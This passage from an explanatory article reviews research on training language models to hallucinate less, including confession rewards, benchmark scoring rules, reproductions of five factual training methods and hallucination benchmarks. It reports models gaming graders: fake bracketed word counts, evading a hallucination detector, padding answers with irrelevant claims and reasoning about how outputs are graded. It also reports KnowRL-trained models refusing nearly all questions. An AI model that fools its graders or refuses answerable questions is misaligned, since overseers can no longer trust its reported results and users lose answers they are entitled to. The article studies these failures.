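Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might earn more reward by confessing honestly than by lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more by cheating. Even if it could also trick the confession grader half the time, an honest confession would still earn more as long as that grader could verify it more than half the time. That is plausible because the model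 can point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for unknown ones.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the model learned to fool the grader by adding false word counts in brackets. As training continued, the grader became less accurate at judging answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

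Confessions are less promising for factual errors. OpenAI reports that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. It might admit that it guessed a birthday, but it probably wouldn't report a wrong date that it consistently produces. The confession grader doesn't need to know the correct answer, so it can't replace a verifier. Even an accurate confession leaves the error in the answer. Barak and colleagues found that confessions seemed to get worse on one test after training, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them.

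### Letting the reward model see the facts

Another approach keeps a single reward but gives the reward model better information. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used this approach early on for models that answer questions about images, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Their ordinary reward model sometimes missed false descriptions, so they also gave it five human-written captions of the image or, for some questions, written explanations of the correct answer, so that it could compare the response with the text.

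Raters were instructed to choose the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied. Collecting 10,000 of these comparisons cost $3,000. The method also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known answer. It penalised long responses too, because they tended to contain more false statements.

These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. Higher scores are better in every column:

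| Training | Helpfulness in conversation (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding false descriptions (MMHal-Bench) | General skills (MMBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF made the model more helpful without making its descriptions more accurate. The augmented version improved both helpfulness and accuracy, and general skills fell by less than one point. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the captions rather than the penalties. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

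### The price of factual training

Factual training seems to affect open-ended conversation more than other skills. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with others, they found little change in maths and coding whichever reward they used, probably because the factual prompts had little to do with those subjects. But on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended conversation, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 14.9 with VeriScore as the reward and to 17.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, its score rose from 87.2 to 88.7 with VeriScore and fell to 85.2 with the all-or-nothing reward.

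Shorter answers did not necessarily lower the model's win rate. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, the model gave shorter answers, but its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was almost unchanged (59.3%, compared with 59.4% before). The raw win rate doesn't correct for judges' preference for long answers, so no adjustment for length raised the model's score.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the model on another language model's rating of overall quality. This raised its AlpacaEval score by only 0.3 points, while the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Using such a rating to reward helpfulness therefore probably does little to reward factual accuracy.

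The conflict also appears in customer support, where a correct but incomplete answer may leave a customer needing a human operator. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares a reward for precision alone with one that also counts how many of an operator's supported claims the answer covers. The combined reward made the model answer more often and match customers' intentions better, but it increased hallucinations. The researchers tried several other measures of helpfulness because different answers can be equally acceptable and human preference labels are expensive and noisy.

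### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published less detail about its own training than is available for these experiments. In its article on confessions, OpenAI says the reward for a model's main answer combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety, compliance with its policies and users' preferences. It acknowledges that these signals can interact to encourage unwanted behaviour. The article doesn't specify the weights, how OpenAI checks correctness, or whether a factual error removes credit for style. OpenAI was more specific about GPT-4 in 2023, when it described collecting comparisons aimed at factual errors.

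OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how its output will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning could make any combined reward easier to exploit. A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more factual claims. Anthropic also found that it confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. o1 and o3 differed in a similar way, and in both cases the results don't show what reward the developer used.

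Some developers of specialised models, including those of *Baichuan-M3*, have published more detail. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes starting with a penalty for unsupported content and adding other penalties as new forms of reward hacking appeared. The developers claim a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3 32B, with negligible losses on general benchmarks. But they used the same detector to calculate the reward and to measure the hallucination rate, so the model may have learned to evade the detector as well as to make fewer errors.

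## Testing whether training made a model more factual

Developers can test a model with a measure separate from its training reward, but the score can still mislead if it doesn't show how often the model guesses.

### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

Kalai and colleagues give an example in OpenAI's article on their preprint. They compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

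| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. Subtracting one point for each error gives o4-mini a score of −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

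GPT-5-mini, the newer model, might have scored lower than o4-mini because it knew less or because it guessed less. For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed (20.6% and 20.2%), so GPT-5-mini now scored higher. It answered nearly every question when given the instruction. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

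### What popular benchmarks reward

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a benchmark that rewards guessing can influence later models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench (a test of programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). Nine of the ten give almost no credit for "I don't know".

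The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest abstention could therefore score below a reply that contains hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which is above 70% for most models. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a model can score perfectly by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence.

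Some tests reward abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more won't help much while the main leaderboards penalise abstaining. This is plausible, although they reviewed scoring rules and did not measure how those rules affect developers' decisions.

### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, much as He and colleagues did in training, and call this an "open rubric". The rule might deduct three points for an error or, equivalently, give abstaining 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalized, as students do in exams.

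Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores without and with this check:

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
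|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

With no stated rule and no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for all four models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces errors. When the question states the rule, the check improves the score at every penalty.

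Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

At a penalty of 0, the researchers changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small gains therefore show only that a second attempt helps, not that abstaining no longer reduces accuracy. At a penalty of 1, the check also improved scores when the question didn't state the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check beneficial.

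The experiment involved no training either. It shows which method a benchmark would favour, but not whether developers would respond or whether their models would hallucinate less if they did. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under stated rules may still guess too often in ordinary use.

### Reproducing five methods

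Even with a good scoring rule, a published gain may depend on one research group's data, settings and judge. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factual training methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could. No method reproduced in full:

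| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Wins against ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactAlign, released model | Change in F1@100 | not given | +2.7 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on answered SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
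| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on other factual requests | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME's results, both FLAME and the ordinary model it was compared with had higher FActScores than published. FLAME's lead was 2.6 points, less than half the published 5.6, and the judge preferred the ordinary model's answers in most comparisons. The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired judge, so they can't tell how much of the difference from the published results comes from the method itself.

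FactAlign gave the most encouraging result. On the same prompts, its released model made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 for the untrained model, and slightly more supported ones (32.4 versus 30.5). The retrained version got worse, but it was trained without the general-domain data that the method needs.

KnowRL's accuracy on answered questions nearly tripled, from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35), but this doesn't show that the model knew more. Accuracy rose because the model refused far more questions. Refusals went from 10.2% to 93.0% of the 500 SimpleQA questions, and correct answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from 440 to 33, which some users would welcome.

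KnowRL's reward makes this behaviour unsurprising. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, refusals reached 97% to 100%, a collapse much like the one Che and colleagues analysed. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the paper, and the other two skipped the initial supervised stage. In a run with the paper's learning rate and the supervised stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

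When Amatya and colleagues reran FactGRPO, precision rose only slightly, and answers contained fewer supported claims than before training. They trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, so they treat the result as a test of the shorter training run and not of the full method. Luo and colleagues also found almost no gain in precision in their rerun, but neither rerun settles whether the published gain was real.

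The researchers reproduced FAITH without its final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved text, because the data for that stage were unavailable at the time. The published gain for the full system was about 10 points, so they didn't test most of that gain. The reproduced model also never refused to answer, although FAITH classified 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as ones the model couldn't answer.

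### The same test for every method

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all five methods, so that differences in the starting model or judge could not explain the results. They used adapters, small sets of added parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. These are the results on short questions:

| Training | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, abstained | SimpleQA, right when answering | TruthfulQA, right |
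|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.0% |

FactGRPO and FAITH had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA because, like o4-mini, they declined fewer questions. The untrained model gave wrong answers to 15.4% of the questions, FactGRPO to 53.4% and FAITH to 95.1%. FLAME was right more often when it answered, mainly because it declined more questions.

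For long answers, VeriScore checked 490 biographies from each model. The researchers also removed claims that another language model had judged irrelevant to the request. In the F1 score, an answer with 20 supported claims gets full recall:

| Training | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
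| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies shrank from 274 words to three after training on short answers, leaving an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1 once irrelevant claims were removed, but this was no longer significant when full recall required 23 supported claims instead of 20. No method was significantly better than the untrained model on a second set of long answers, which responded to varied factual requests.

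### True claims that nobody asked for

For each model that wrote full biographies, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. An early version of FactGRPO generated a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez that consisted of a statement that it didn't know him, followed by general facts about garden design. This biography scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual accuracy and 0 for relevance.

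Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims, but there is little evidence that training made the padding worse. FactGRPO's padding rate of 36% was the lowest of any model that wrote full biographies. Removing irrelevant claims reduced the number of supported claims in its average biography by 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model.

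The training may have been too weak to change much. The researchers scored all the models' answers with each method's own reward. Under FLAME's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's. Under KnowRL's reward, KnowRL's answers scored about the same as the untrained model's. If training doesn't raise the reward it was meant to raise, the result is weak evidence about whether that reward would improve accuracy. Most of the larger changes, such as FAITH's one-line biographies, had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stage changed precision by less than three points.

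The comparison has other limits, most of which Amatya and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each method only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also used one fairly small model and less computation than the original experiments. FLAME is designed to train a model on its own answers, but here it used answers from Llama 2 70B. KnowRL's reward was built for short questions, so its poor biographies are weaker evidence against it than its SimpleQA results. The study shows that the published gains don't transfer easily to another setup, but it doesn't show what longer training or larger models would achieve.

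### How accurate VeriScore is

Errors by the verifier could also hide a real improvement. To check this, two of the researchers separately labelled 300 claims using search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

About a third of those rejected claims were therefore supported, so measured precision is probably too low. If the same rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to an actual precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

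The share of unsupported claims that VeriScore accepted works out at about 7% in the audit, compared with half in the earlier comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Claims on which two people agree are probably easier to judge, and the result also depends on the language model that runs VeriScore, so neither figure would necessarily hold in other tests.

The relevance filter had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so nearly half of the removed claims were relevant. The rates of padding above are therefore probably too high.

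The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The biographies were the same in both cases, so a claimed gain can depend on which evidence the verifier uses.

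The F1 score of the untrained model's biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331 when full recall required 29 supported claims instead of 5. VeriScore also extracted different lists of claims from more than half of the answers when it was run twice on the same set.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Benchmarks show how often released models make errors, but not which training method worked. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model classifies each response.

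If $c$ responses are correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures besides accuracy are

$$\text{net score} = 100\,\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each error. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Two models that each get 20 of 100 questions wrong can therefore have different hallucination rates. If the first gets 70 right and abstains on 10, its rate is 67%. If the second gets 20 right and abstains on 60, its rate is 25%.

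When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

Scores are now much higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures for the first and third of these models imply the following, with estimates marked "about":

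| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model tested, but it makes nearly five times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon. It would score higher than Carbon only if each error subtracted less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

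Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded on the original version was 57%, by GPT-5.5. Because the new version lowers most models' scores, the rise to 68% probably reflects real progress, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions is only 0.2 points, so memorised answers don't seem to explain the gains.

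Leaderboards have also begun to give some credit for abstaining. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, AA-Omniscience counts for 10% through accuracy and 5% through avoiding hallucinations, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If the ranking adds these weighted scores, a model like Gemini 4 Carbon raises its score by answering rather than abstaining only when its chance of being right is above about 58%. Artificial Analysis' test of legal work is stricter and gives no credit to any document with a material hallucination.

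### Longer answers with citations

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. It has 950 opening questions, and a language model writes the follow-ups. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim.

The judge extracts individual claims and looks up their sources, reading full papers when necessary, except in programming, where it assesses whole responses. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source can't be found or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only whether the cited paper existed would have missed this error.

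The hallucination rate is the share of extracted claims that fail either check. This includes true claims with a wrong citation, so the rate doesn't directly measure falsehood. It also differs from the rate in AA-Omniscience, which counts questions and leaves out the correct answers.

The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. These models are older than those leading AA-Omniscience, so current rates may well be lower.

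The choice of questions also greatly affects the results. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, whose topics are well documented online, and that GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. They designed their benchmark to be harder, so its rates don't describe ordinary use either.

Their judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This check covered only ten responses, all about research, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

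### Checking a claimed gain

The examples in this checklist come from Amatya and colleagues' tests:

| Check | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is it a share of all questions or only of those the model answered? | The first can rise through guessing, the second through refusing |
| Abstention | How many questions did the model decline, and how many of those could it have answered? | Fewer errors may come with fewer correct answers |
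| Claim count | How many supported claims does an average answer contain, and how does the score treat answers with none? | FAITH's precision on one test was 10% with empty answers counted as zero and 78% without them |
| Relevance | Does the gain remain after removing true claims that don't address the request? | On varied factual requests, this lowered precision by 11 to 15 points for models that wrote full answers |
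| Evidence source | Where did the verifier look, and did it count missing evidence as an error? | A model can lose points for true but poorly documented facts |
| Judge | Did the same judge supply the training reward, and did people check its verdicts? | Replacing GPT-4o with an open judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels |
| Untrained baseline | Did the researchers test the starting model with the same questions, judge and settings? | A regenerated version of LongFact shifted scores by about 19 points for an identical model |
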